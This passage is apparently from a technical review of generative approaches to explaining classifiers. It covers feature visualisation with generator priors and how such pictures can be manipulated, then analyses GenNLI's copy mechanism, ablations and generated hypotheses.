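3. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the score back through the image to the code.
4. The program adjusts the code, leaving both networks as they are, and repeats.

The objective becomes a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖, where the small penalty keeps the code h in a reasonable range. The images looked much more like photographs than earlier ones did. The generator G adds what it learned from its own training photographs, including textures, colours and the layout of whole objects.

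A realistic picture can still reveal a fault in the network. In one case from the 2019 survey, a search for an image that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch" produced branches with no bird. This suggested that the network could mention a bird without seeing one. The researchers confirmed it by erasing the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, after which the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

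Using a generator doesn't guarantee natural images, because the naturalness comes from the photographs used to train it. In *Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations*, Karagounis (2024) trained a generator using only a frozen classifier's loss. Its outputs worked as adversarial perturbations, small changes that mislead a classifier. They changed the predicted label about 94.5% of the time when added to real photographs at up to 35 of the 255 brightness levels. Karagounis proposes this fooling rate as a measure of visualisation quality. It measures how strongly a pattern affects the classifier, but a pattern can score well without being informative to a human reader.

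*Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) instead trains a generator on real digits, conditioned on the classifier's confidence in each one. A user can then hold the generator's input noise fixed and lower the requested confidence to see what makes a digit harder to classify. In the paper's tests, this was mainly the digit's shape, blur and added noise. But when the researchers ran the classifier on the generated digits, its confidence was often quite different from the requested level. This check is easy to run and worth doing with any such generator.

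Yu and Wang show that a classifier's weights can contain more information about the training data than its outputs do. Under certain conditions, the weights that training converges to must satisfy a set of equations involving the training examples closest to the decision boundary. Yu and Wang trained a generator to produce images that satisfy those equations for a given classifier. The generator produced recognisable digits and faces, although it was given no real images. Besides the classifier, the method relies on a theory of how training converges and an assumed distribution of labels.

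### Changing the classifier: energy-based and robust models

The methods so far leave the classifier alone and add something next to it. Another approach is to train the classifier so that its scores also say something about p(x). Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that the logits of an ordinary classifier can define a joint distribution. If f(x)[y] is the logit for label y, then

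p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes everything sum to one. Adding over the labels gives p(x), and dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives back the usual softmax probabilities. An energy-based model is one that defines probabilities like this, with the negative logit as the energy, so that low energy means high probability.

Ordinary training leaves this p(x) almost unconstrained. Suppose a two-label classifier gives one image logits of 5 and 3 and another image logits of 105 and 103. It assigns the first label a probability of 88% for both images, but the formula makes the second image e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the first. The classification loss never penalises this difference in p(x) because it depends only on the gap between the logits.

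The model therefore needs a second kind of training. *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics* (2023) splits the objective into log p(y|x), which it optimizes as in ordinary classifier training, and log p(x), which it optimizes by contrastive divergence. Contrastive divergence raises the probability of real data and lowers that of the model's own samples. Grathwohl and colleagues obtained samples that rivalled those of the image generators of the time, and better-calibrated confidence. But this training produces a new classifier, so the samples are evidence about that classifier and can't show what the original had learned.

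Adversarial training also changes the classifier, by training it on examples with small perturbations chosen to increase its error as much as possible. Afterwards, faint speckle has less effect on the scores, so a search has to make larger changes to the input, and these often look like parts of the object the label names.

Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, compared two classifiers of this kind on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with ten labels. One was an ordinary softmax classifier with adversarial training. The other was a set of ten networks, each trained to separate one label's images from perturbed images of the others, whose scores Yin treats as estimates of log p(x|y) up to a constant. Yin measured how close the generated images were to the training data using FID, a distance between two sets of images for which lower is better:

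| | Softmax classifier | Ten-network generative classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on clean images | 90.83% | 88.12% |
| Accuracy on perturbed images | 70.17% | 72.27% |
| FID after 7 search steps | 61.84 | 50.38 |
| FID after 10 search steps | 66.15 | 54.78 |

The generative classifier's images were closer to the real ones, which fits the idea that it learned more about what each label looks like. But some of the colour and layout was there before the search began, because Yin drew the starting images from a bell-curve distribution fitted to the real images of each label, rather than from plain noise. Three more steps made the FID worse for both classifiers, so a higher score from the classifier did not mean a more realistic image.

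### The attribution problem

A readable picture mixes information from the classifier with information from the penalty, the generator or the starting image, and it is hard to separate them by looking. Extending the two-pixel example shows why. Add a third pixel with a weight of zero, so that it has no effect on the score, and use a penalty that pulls the image towards an average photograph m:

R(x) = λ‖x − m‖²

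The search settles at x = m + w/(2λ), where w is the list of weights (2, 1, 0). With λ = 0.5, the three pixels end up 2, 1 and 0 above their values in the average photograph. With a penalty ten times stronger, the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the picture is mostly the average photograph. In both cases, the penalty alone determines the third pixel's value because that pixel has a weight of 0.

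Running the same search for a second label, with the same penalty and starting image, lets the reader discount whatever the penalty adds regardless of the label, since it appears in both pictures.

But a good generator also contains information about which details tend to occur together. Suppose the brightness of the first and third pixels has a correlation of 0.9 in photographs, and the penalty reflects this. If each pixel has a variance of one and no other pixels are correlated, the three pixels end up 2, 1 and 1.8 away from the average. The third pixel now changes with the label almost as much as the first, although it still has no effect on the score. A matched comparison would wrongly identify it as something the classifier had learned.

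A common argument for the method, made by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in *Feature Visualization* (2017), is that optimisation separates what causes a network's response from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) repeats it. The argument holds for an unpenalised search that starts from noise, where every change comes from the score's gradient, but not for a search through a generator that has learned which things appear together. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that grass in a generated image of a lawn mower would make it more likely that the classifier had learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns might well draw the grass anyway.

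They tested how much the generator contributed to the images by training three new classifiers, each with 1,000 ordinary ImageNet labels and 1,000 labels for altered copies. For the first classifier they cut the altered photographs into quarters and shuffled them, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. With the same generator each time, the search produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and blur for the altered labels, while the images for the ordinary labels often had coherent objects and realistic colours. This is good evidence that layout, colour and sharpness in these pictures depend on the classifier. The grass is typical of the label and could still have come from either network.

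The same researchers found no relation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so choosing the clearest images doesn't select the best evidence. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that a powerful prior may make misleading images more likely.

### Changing the picture while the behaviour stays the same

Even with a weak penalty, the picture might have little to do with how the network processes ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, investigated this for the standard method from *Feature Visualization*. They call a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing what the unit does on relevant test data, and they found two ways to do so. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested a separate question, whether people can learn anything from such pictures,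 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

The first is a "fooling circuit". Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers trained a detector E that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that appear during a search. Then they wired up a new unit A, in effect like this, with k a very large number and ReLU a function that replaces negative values with zero:

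A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A behaves like the feather unit. During a search, E is 0, so the second term is zero and the search produces a picture of a doughnut. With a circuit like this for every label, they could shuffle all the pictures in the last layer of the classifier Inception-V1, or make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

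The second way needs no detector. Searches usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until activation exceeds the natural range. In one layer of another classifier, ResNet-50, this made the pictures for all 512 units nearly identical without changing the classifier's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people may rarely have reason to sabotage their own network, though a company might want to hide something from an auditor. They therefore also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. For each label, they compared every layer's activations for generated pictures with its activations for photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs with the same label score 1 and photographs with different labels score 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the generated pictures scored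 close to 0, which means that in those layers a picture made for "cat" resembled cat photographs about as little as a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

A reviewer suggested that this might happen with any unusual image, so the researchers repeated the comparison with two other photo collections, one of which contains no ImageNet categories. Photographs within the same category still produced more similar activations than the generated pictures did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary shift in the type of image therefore isn't enough to explain the result. However, the result comes from one visualisation method on one network. Passing the check also wouldn't prove much, because a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass even if the "cow" unit responded to the grass.

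They also proved that, for functions as flexible as neural networks, knowing where a function reaches its highest and lowest values, and what those values are, doesn't guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than always guessing the midpoint between the two values. For example, one function on the numbers from 0 to 1 might stay near 0 until 0.99 and then rise sharply to 1, while another rises sharply at 0.01 and stays high. They have the same highest and lowest points but disagree almost everywhere in between. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how informative the pictures are for the networks that people actually train. The researchers respond that even very simple functions can produce the problem.

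The manipulation also worked on a more robust network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The original detector still recognised synthetic images 99.2% of the time, and the silent units still worked, reducing accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. A different search could get around a particular trick, for example by stopping before the activation becomes unnaturally high, but Geirhos and colleagues expect that someone could then adapt the trick. They point to later work by Bareeva and colleagues (2024), who manipulated the pictures by fine-tuning a network instead of adding units to it.

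They advise using these pictures to form hypotheses about a network, not to confirm them, and looking at real examples as well. *Probing the Probes* compares the two, and its synthetic images were consistent with the patterns in the real images that best matched each concept. Real examples aren't a complete safeguard, because other researchers have shown that someone with access to a network can also change which photographs activate a unit most.

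## The GenNLI experiment and its copy mechanism

GenNLI uses one model to both label sentence pairs and generate hypotheses, so a reader doesn't have to separate the classifier's contribution from that of an outside penalty or image generator. But some of the generated text may come from the premise, because GenNLI can copy words directly from it. Copying greatly improved the model's accuracy, and the hypotheses it generates closely resemble their premises.

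Ding and colleagues designed GenNLI for situations where labelled data is scarce or unreliable. With 100 training pairs per label, it classified 50.6% of SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 49.3% for RoBERTa, a discriminative model pre-trained on a large amount of text. With 500 pairs per label, RoBERTa was 15 points ahead, and with the full training set it scored 91.7% to GenNLI's 82.2%. The small-data figures slightly overstate GenNLI's performance, because most of them match the result from whichever of six training losses did best at that size. With the paper's default loss, GenNLI scored 50.0% instead of 50.6% at 100 pairs per label.

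### Where the label enters the model

GenNLI estimates p(hypothesis | premise, label) one word at a time. An encoder first reads the premise with two LSTMs, one left to right and the other right to left. It then joins their states at each position to produce a vector for each premise word in context.

A decoder, another LSTM, then works through the hypothesis from left to right. At each position, its state h summarises the start token and the hypothesis so far. An attention step compares h with the vector of each premise word and turns the results into weights a₁, a₂, … that add up to one. A premise word gets a large weight if it is relevant to the next word of the hypothesis. The context vector s is the weighted average of the premise vectors.

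The model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary from these two vectors and the label embedding v:

p_vocab = softmax(V′(V[h, s, v] + b) + b′)

The square brackets mean that the three vectors are joined end to end, and V, V′, b and b′ are learned. The label affects the vocabulary probabilities directly through v and indirectly through the label-specific start token, which changes h and, through h, the attention weights. Ding and colleagues also tried transformers in place of the LSTMs and got similar results.

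### How the copy mechanism works

People who write hypotheses often start from the premise and change a little of it. Ding and colleagues noticed that some hypotheses just add "not", while others replace a phrase with a more general one, such as "soccer game" with "sport". They added a copy mechanism because it should make the next word easier to predict when there is little training data, and encourage the model to pay more attention to the words that differ between the two sentences.

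Attention lets a network access the premise, but it isn't enough on its own for accurate copying. *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) tested this by having networks reproduce random strings of symbols inside a fixed pattern. A network with ordinary attention got the whole output right 69.4% of the time when it had to repeat one string and 2.6% when it had to repeat two. Their network with a copy mechanism, CopyNet, did so 93.7% and 77.5% of the time.

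GenNLI's copy mechanism adds a copy gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that the model recomputes at every position:

g = σ(w · [h, s, v] + b_copy)

Here w and b_copy are learned, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula also includes the label embedding v, so the model can copy more under one label than another.

The paper gives the formula for the gate but not the one that combines copying with the vocabulary. It cites CopyNet, which has no gate, because the scores for copying and for generating compete in a single softmax. An explicit gate is the design of the pointer-generator network, which See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, developed for summarising news articles. According to Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism*, it has become the de facto standard. In its usual form, the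 calculation for each word of the output is:

1. Compute the gate g.
2. For each word in the source text, add up the attention weights of all the positions where it occurs. This is the word's copying probability.
3. Compute the vocabulary probabilities.
4. Mix the two, giving copying the weight g and the vocabulary the weight 1 − g.

As a formula, where xᵢ is the word at position i of the source:

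P(word) = g × (sum of aᵢ over positions where xᵢ is the word) + (1 − g) × p_vocab(word)

See and colleagues define their gate as the probability of generating, the reverse of GenNLI's, and compute it from the previous output word where GenNLI uses the label embedding. Their gate adds 1,153 parameters to a network of 21.5 million. They prefer it to CopyNet's shared softmax because it can raise or lower the probability of all copied words at once.

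For an invented example, take the premise "A man is playing a flute" and a hypothesis that so far reads "A man is playing a". Suppose "flute" has an attention weight of 0.80 and the two occurrences of "a" have 0.02 and 0.04. The last two columns show the probability of the next word for two values of the gate:

| Next word | Copying probability | Vocabulary probability | Gate at 0.7 | Gate at 0.3 |
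| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flute | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.563 | 0.247 |
| instrument | 0 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| a | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.019 |

The word "instrument" isn't in the premise, so it can only come from the vocabulary. When a rare name is in the premise but missing from the vocabulary, copying lets the model give the name its own probability instead of writing or scoring it as "unknown".

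If the gate is 0.7 under one label and 0.3 under another, and the other columns are the same for both, "flute" adds 0.82 to the log-likelihood ratio for the first label and "instrument" subtracts 0.85. So the gate can provide evidence about the label.

### Generative training and the infinilog loss

Ding and colleagues trained GenNLI in two stages. For the first 20 passes through the data, they maximised the log-probability of each human-written hypothesis given its premise and correct label. This is ordinary language-model training and does not use the wrong labels. For the next 15 passes, they fine-tuned the model as a classifier, using a loss that compares the labels.

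The standard choice for the second stage is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. Ding and colleagues introduced a variant that they call the infinilog loss. For a hypothesis h, a premise p and a correct label y, it is

loss = −log p(h | p, y) + log Σ p(h | p, y′), summed over the wrong labels y′

Log loss has the same form, but its sum includes the correct label. When all labels are equally common, the infinilog loss is the negative log odds of the correct label.

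The difference matters most for pairs that the model already classifies correctly. Suppose a hypothesis has a log-probability of −20 under the correct label and −22 and −23 under the other two. The log loss is 0.17 and the infinilog loss is −1.69. If training lowers both wrong labels' log-probabilities by another 10, the log loss falls almost to zero, its lower bound, while the infinilog loss falls to −11.69. Each unit by which the gap widens reduces the infinilog loss by the same amount, however confident the model already is.

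With the full SNLI training set, infinilog gave 82.2% accuracy. Softmax-margin, a version of log loss that adds a fixed penalty to each wrong label, came second at 81.9%, and log loss gave 80.7%. Infinilog did best on four of the paper's five datasets with all the training data, but softmax-margin usually did better with less.

### What each part adds to accuracy

Ding and colleagues removed parts of the model and its training one at a time. They reported results for SNLI and for RTE, a much smaller dataset with about 2,400 training pairs and only two labels, entailment and not entailment.

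| Version | SNLI | RTE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full GenNLI | 82.2% | 62.6% |
| Without the copy mechanism | 74.4% | 54.7% |
| Without generative training | 80.1% | 60.3% |
| Without discriminative fine-tuning | 79.1% | 61.7% |
| Generating the premise from the hypothesis | 77.1% | 59.7% |

Copying makes by far the largest difference, nearly eight points on both datasets. Without it, the RTE score is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On SNLI, which has about 9,800 test pairs, a gap of this size is far too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs. The RTE figures are less certain because they come from a development set of a few hundred pairs, which Ding and colleagues also used to select their models. The margin of error on one such score is several points, so the 0.9 points that fine-tuning adds on RTE could easily be noise.

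The ablation shows that copying helps, but it doesn't separate the reasons for adding it. Accuracy could rise because the model spends less capacity predicting repeated words, because it concentrates on the words that differ, or because it can handle words outside its vocabulary. Ding and colleagues also tested whether copying helps when the training and test data come from different datasets, such as when the model trains on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from several genres, and is tested on SICK, a smaller inference dataset. They found no consistent trend.

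### Generating the premise from the hypothesis

The last row of the table shows a reversed model, which estimates p(premise | hypothesis, label). Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons why this version is less accurate. First, the original direction follows the order in which people wrote the SNLI pairs. Second, the premise of an entailment pair often contains more information than the hypothesis, and leaving information out should be easier than adding it.

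But the reverse direction has an advantage. As Gururangan and colleagues found, the wording of an SNLI hypothesis often gives away its label, and GenNLI can exploit this. If p(hypothesis | premise, label) hardly depended on the premise, GenNLI would be classifying from the hypothesis alone. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, showed that the reversed model can rule this out. Its classification rule is

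p(label | premise, hypothesis) ∝ p(premise | hypothesis, label) × p(label | hypothesis)

The last factor contains all the information the hypothesis alone gives about the label, and the designer can set it to one third for every label. Under each label, the probabilities of all possible premises add up to one. So if someone averages the classifier's answers over every premise the model could generate for a hypothesis, each label comes out at exactly one third, which means the hypothesis alone gives no evidence for any label.

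Asael and colleagues tested this with BART, a pre-trained encoder-decoder. Besides the usual SNLI test set, they used a "hard" subset of pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong:

| BART classifier | SNLI test set | Hard subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis only | 70.4% | 31.6% |
| Discriminative | 90.8% | 81.0% |
| Reversed generative, equal priors | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Reversed generative, fine-tuned as a classifier | 86.3% | 82.2% |

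The discriminative model loses almost ten points on the hard pairs, and the reversed model loses none. When Asael and colleagues replaced the equal priors with the predictions of a hypothesis-only classifier, the reversed model rose to 84.4% on the full test set and fell to 67.2% on the hard subset, so the bias does enter through the prior. They also added an artificial bias to another dataset by starting each hypothesis with a token that often indicated the label. As the token became more reliable, the discriminative model got worse on hard pairs without the token, while the reversed generative model stayed about the same.

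Before fine-tuning, the reversed model avoided the bias but was less accurate than the discriminative model, even on the hard pairs. Fine-tuning reintroduced some bias but produced the best score on those pairs, about one point above the discriminative model.

Asael and colleagues think the generative task is hard because most of a premise has little to do with the label. In a version of SNLI where people highlighted the words that explained each label, they marked fewer than 21% of the premise words on average. A model that generates premises has to learn to predict the rest too. The generated premises were also repetitive. Their self-BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a set of texts have in common, was 0.80, compared with 0.59 for the human-written premises.

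### Six generated hypotheses

To interpret how GenNLI works, Ding and colleagues used greedy decoding to generate hypotheses from two models trained on SICK, one on the full training set of about 4,500 pairs and the other on 500 pairs per label. The paper prints six of these hypotheses in its main text. The last column below shows how many words of each complete hypothesis also occur in its premise, and an ellipsis marks words left out of the longer sentences.

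| Training data | Label | Premise | Generated hypothesis | Words found in the premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Neutral | A man is sitting near a bike and is writing a note. | A man is sitting in a bike and … in a busy area. | 12 of 16 |
| Full | Entailment | People wearing costumes are gathering in a forest … | People wearing costumes are looking in a forest. | 8 of 8 |
| Full | Contradiction | There is no child holding a water gun … | A child is holding a water gun. | 7 of 7 |
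| 500 per label | Neutral | A little girl and a woman … are getting splashed by a city fountain. | A little girl is playing in the background. | 3 of 8 |
| 500 per label | Entailment | A man is playing a flute. | A flute is being played by a man. | 5 of 8 |
| 500 per label | Contradiction | There is no man on a rock high above some trees … | A man is on a rock high above some trees … | 16 of 16 |

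Ding and colleagues judged the generated sentences fluent and consistent with their labels. They also noted that the sentences were not very diverse, resembled their premises and were shorter than the human-written hypotheses, which they attributed partly to greedy decoding. They based these judgements on reading the output, and didn't report how many generated hypotheses fit their labels or what independent readers thought of them.

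The judgement of fluency applies to SICK's short, simple sentences. An appendix prints four hypotheses from models trained on RTE, and these are much less fluent. In one, James Bond "is a member of the film", and in another, Microsoft "was boosting of its hotmail e-mail".

In the first row, the neutral example starts with the same four words as the premise, "A man is sitting". The premise continues with "near", but the model writes "in". This word doesn't occur in the premise, so its copying probability is zero and it must have come from the vocabulary. It puts the man inside the bike, which looks like a mistake and has nothing to do with the label. The next seven words follow the premise, up to "a note". The model then adds "in a busy area", of which only "a" could be a copy.

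This addition makes the sentence neutral, since the premise doesn't mention how busy the place is. So the model seems to have learned that a neutral hypothesis adds a detail the premise leaves open, but it may not have learned to make up such details. The same four words appear in the human-written hypothesis for this pair, which the decoder doesn't receive when it generates. Most likely, the phrase also occurs in the training data and the model reproduced it from there.

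In the contradiction example, the premise is "There is no child holding a water gun or getting sprayed with water," and the generated hypothesis is "A child is holding a water gun." Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and the last four, "holding a water gun," appear there as a continuous phrase. The model could therefore have produced the whole sentence with the gate fully open to copying.

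This sentence is a contradiction because the model dropped "There is no" and put "is" back after "child", which turned a denial into a claim. A left-to-right model makes this change early, since starting with "A child" instead of "There is no child" already steers the sentence toward a claim. A reader can tell that the label was "contradiction" only by comparing the sentence with its premise and noticing that "no" is missing.

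It is also unclear whether the label caused the omission. Both printed contradiction examples have a premise that starts with "There is no", and a model that begins most of its sentences with "A" might drop those words whatever the label. Generating hypotheses for the same premise under "entailment" and "neutral" would settle this, but the paper doesn't include any premise under two labels. Its six examples are therefore weaker evidence about the label's effect than Ding and Gimpel's news items, where each label appears with the same latent variable.

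The example in the main text, "A child is holding a water gun", probably came from the model before discriminative fine-tuning, not from the finished classifier. The appendix lists that sentence as the output before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the output for the same premise and label was a different, ungrammatical sentence. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same model should not produce both.

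Ding and colleagues thought the entailment examples generally looked better than the contradictions. One possible reason is that leaving details out of a true sentence usually gives another true sentence, so a model can often produce an entailment by copying part of the premise. For a contradiction, it has to change the premise in the right place. SICK also has only 665 training examples of contradiction, so the "small" training set had three quarters as many as the full one. GenNLI can do more than delete words. In the flute example, it correctly turned an active sentence into a passive one, supplying "being", "played" and "by" from its vocabulary.

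### Does copying cause the resemblance?

Ding and colleagues write that the resemblance "is not surprising", because they assume the decoder relies heavily on the copy mechanism, but they didn't measure this reliance. Two years later, Ding's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Accuracy* (2022), still presented it as an assumption.

The generated hypotheses would somewhat resemble their premises even without a copy mechanism, because such resemblance is common in the training data. In the six printed examples, 51 of the 63 generated words (81%) also occur in the premise, compared with 53 of the 80 words (66%) in the human-written hypotheses for the same pairs. A model that imitated the human writers perfectly would still produce hypotheses that share most of their words with the premise.

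The best evidence for the assumption is another comparison in the GenNLI appendix, which gives hypotheses from models with and without copying for three SICK premises. All 31 words generated with copying occur in the premises, compared with only 14 of the 31 generated without it, and most of those 14 are common words like "a" and "is". For the water-gun premise, the model without copying generated "A dog is jumping in the water." For a premise about children in uniforms standing at a gate, it generated a hypothesis about a man sitting on a ball.

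Three premises are a small sample, but the difference is large, and it may explain why accuracy fell so much without copying. The sentences generated without copying have almost nothing to do with their premises, and a model that makes little use of the premise has to classify mainly from the hypothesis. On SNLI, the version without copying scored 74.4%, only four points above the hypothesis-only BART classifier. This explanation is only plausible, because the generated sentences come from SICK and the accuracy from SNLI.

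Removing the copy mechanism also seems to have weakened the model's use of the premise in general, so the loss of resemblance might not come from the loss of copying alone. A more direct test would keep the trained model as it is and record or change the gate during generation.

*To Point or Not to Point* (Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much pointer-generator networks copy and tested what happens when one is forced to generate more. In a model trained on news summaries that stay close to the article, copying had an average weight of about 80%, and the model used its vocabulary mainly for punctuation that cut copied sentences short. When forced to generate more, this model produced only simple paraphrases and introduced factual errors. The same architecture trained on XSum, a dataset whose summaries are hard to copy from the article, rarely copied anything except names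 and quotations. How much the model copies therefore depends on its training data, and a copy gate alone doesn't make the output resemble the source.

The gate can also behave differently when a model writes its own text. See and colleagues' summariser gave copying a weight of about 47% at the end of training, when it was predicting the next word of human-written summaries, and 83% when it wrote its own. They think the weight probably rose because the model no longer had a human's words to follow. GenNLI likewise scores human-written hypotheses when it classifies and continues from its own words when it generates. If its gate behaves the same way, its generated hypotheses contain more copying than the classifier relies on to choose a label.

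## How copying hides the effect of the label

In GenNLI, words copied from the premise are often about equally probable under every label, so they provide little evidence for any one label. A hypothesis made mostly of copied words can look like a near copy of the premise, even when the label strongly affected one of its words.

### Splitting the evidence into words

By the chain rule, the log-likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per word:

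log p(x|y) − log p(x|y′) = Σ [log p(xₜ | earlier words, y) − log p(xₜ | earlier words, y′)]

In GenNLI, every probability also depends on the premise. Take the premise "A man is playing a flute" and the hypothesis "A man is not playing a flute", and compare the labels "contradiction" and "entailment". Suppose that at each of the six copied words, the copy gate is 0.9 and the matching premise word has an attention weight of 0.95 under both labels. The vocabulary gives the word a probability of 0.02 under "contradiction" and 0.05 under "entailment". With the usual formula for mixing the two, the word's total probability is

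- contradiction: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.857
- entailment: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.860

The ratio is 0.997, which adds −0.0035 to the sum. Without copying, the same vocabulary probabilities would give a ratio of 0.4 and add −0.92. At this gate and attention weight, the vocabulary can add at most 0.1 to a probability that is already 0.855, so no vocabulary difference could raise the ratio above 1.12.

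The word "not" isn't in the premise, so it has to come from the vocabulary. Suppose the gate is 0.6 and the vocabulary probability 0.05 under "contradiction", against 0.9 and 0.001 under "entailment":

- contradiction: 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02
- entailment: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

This ratio is 200, the product of a factor of 50 from the vocabulary and a factor of 4 from the gate, and it adds 5.30 to the sum. The six copied words together subtract 0.02. The total is 5.28, or odds of about 196 to 1 for contradiction, and nearly all of it comes from one of the seven words.

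These numbers are invented, but trained models show a similar concentration. Asael and colleagues applied integrated gradients, a method that scores each input word by its contribution to a classifier's output, to sentence-pair models. More than 70% of the premise words scored between −0.1 and 0.1, and fewer than 6% scored above 0.3 or below −0.3. The premises that their reversed model generated for the hypothesis "the woman is young" show a similar pattern. Under "contradiction" the woman is elderly, under "entailment" she is young, and under "neutral" the sentence doesn't mention her age. The rest of each premise is about benches, streets and clothes.

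As the neutral premise shows, a missing word can matter as much as a new one. The model scores absent words only indirectly, through whatever comes in their place, including the symbol that ends the text. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a flute in a park" and the hypothesis stops after "flute". If the end symbol has a probability of 0.5 at that point under "entailment" and 0.1 under "neutral", stopping there adds 1.6 to the log-likelihood ratio for entailment, but readers can't see this effect in the printed sentence.

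Hypothesis lengths in SNLI differ enough between labels for a model to learn such a pattern. Gururangan and colleagues found that 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven tokens or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis had nine. They also found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consisted entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. That is a ratio of 44 to 1, so a fully copied hypothesis can be strong evidence for entailment even if it contains no revealing word. In an eight-word hypothesis, a ratio of 1.6 at each word would produce about that ratio overall. For that to happen, the gate or the attention weights would have to differ between labels, but the flute example assumed they were the same.

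### What greedy decoding leaves out

Greedy decoding can hide a large change in the probabilities, because its output shows only which word came first. Suppose the model has written "A man is" and the next word has these probabilities:

| Next word | Under entailment | Under contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| playing | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| not | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| all others | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The label "contradiction" makes "not" eight times as probable, but greedy decoding produces "playing" under both labels. If the same thing happens at the later words, the two hypotheses will be identical, and a reader would conclude that the label has no effect. Yet when the model classifies a human-written hypothesis with "not" in this position, the word raises the odds of contradiction by a factor of eight.

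With sampling, "not" would appear at this point in 40% of contradictions and 5% of entailments. Detecting a difference that large takes about 18 samples per label, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for generated features.

Other search methods have the same weakness. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) studied beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial outputs at each step instead of one. Only 20% of the words in the translations it produced had a probability below 0.7, while the words in human translations were much less probable. If the same pattern holds for hypotheses, search leaves out many of the improbable words that can provide most of the evidence when the model classifies human writing.

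### Four sources of resemblance

A generated text can resemble its source because of the architecture, the training data, the decoding method, or a rule the classifier has learned. How much the resemblance reveals depends on its cause. If people wrote the training hypotheses by editing premises, a generated hypothesis that stays close to its premise shows that the model has learned what the data look like. If the model has learned to treat overlap as a sign of entailment, the closeness is a clue to how it classifies. Resemblance caused by a copy gate that opens too readily, or by a decoder that favours high-probability words, reveals much less about the labels.

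Each source has a test:

| Source | Test | Result that points to this source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Lower the copy gate in the trained model and keep everything else the same | Overlap with the premise falls |
| Training data | Measure overlap in the human-written pairs, label by label | It matches the overlap in samples from the model |
| Decoding | Sample from the same model at temperature 1 | Overlap is lower than with greedy decoding |
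| Learned rule | Classify pairs with full overlap but no entailment | The model labels them "entailment" |

More than one test can come out positive. A model trained on edited premises will probably also learn to open its gate, for instance.

Choi and colleagues trained a news summariser to use its copy mechanism only for words outside its vocabulary. The average weight on copying fell from 77.3% to 1.8%, but the share of summary words that didn't occur in the article rose only from 0.25% to 0.28%. In human-written summaries, it was about 17%. The model still repeated the article, now by generating the words from its vocabulary. Training partly encouraged this by still rewarding attention weights that pointed to the matching word in the article. In GenNLI, removing the copy mechanism removed most of the overlap in the three printed comparisons, so the summariser's result may not apply there.

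How often a model copies its input depends partly on the decoding method. Ott and colleagues studied translation models that had attention but no copy gate. In 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs, the "translation" was mostly a copy of the source sentence. They counted a sentence as a copy if at least half of the distinct words in it and its source combined appeared in both. For English to French, greedy decoding produced copies 2.6% of the time, and beam search with 20 candidates 3.5% of the time. The effect grows when the training data contain more copies. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports around 50% copies in beam search output when about 10% of the training data were copies.

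*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that even a perfectly trained model would have this problem. Suppose 1% of the training outputs are copies and the other 99% are spread evenly over 200 valid translations. Each valid translation then has a probability of about 0.5%, so the copy is the most probable single output. A perfect search for the most probable text would return the copy every time, while sampling would return it 1% of the time.

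In practice, decoders work word by word and often miss the copy, because a French translation is unlikely to begin with an English word. Ott and colleagues found that after copying about three words, the model was very likely to copy the rest. A premise and its hypothesis are in the same language and often begin with the same words, such as "A man is", so copying probably starts much more easily when generating a hypothesis than when translating.

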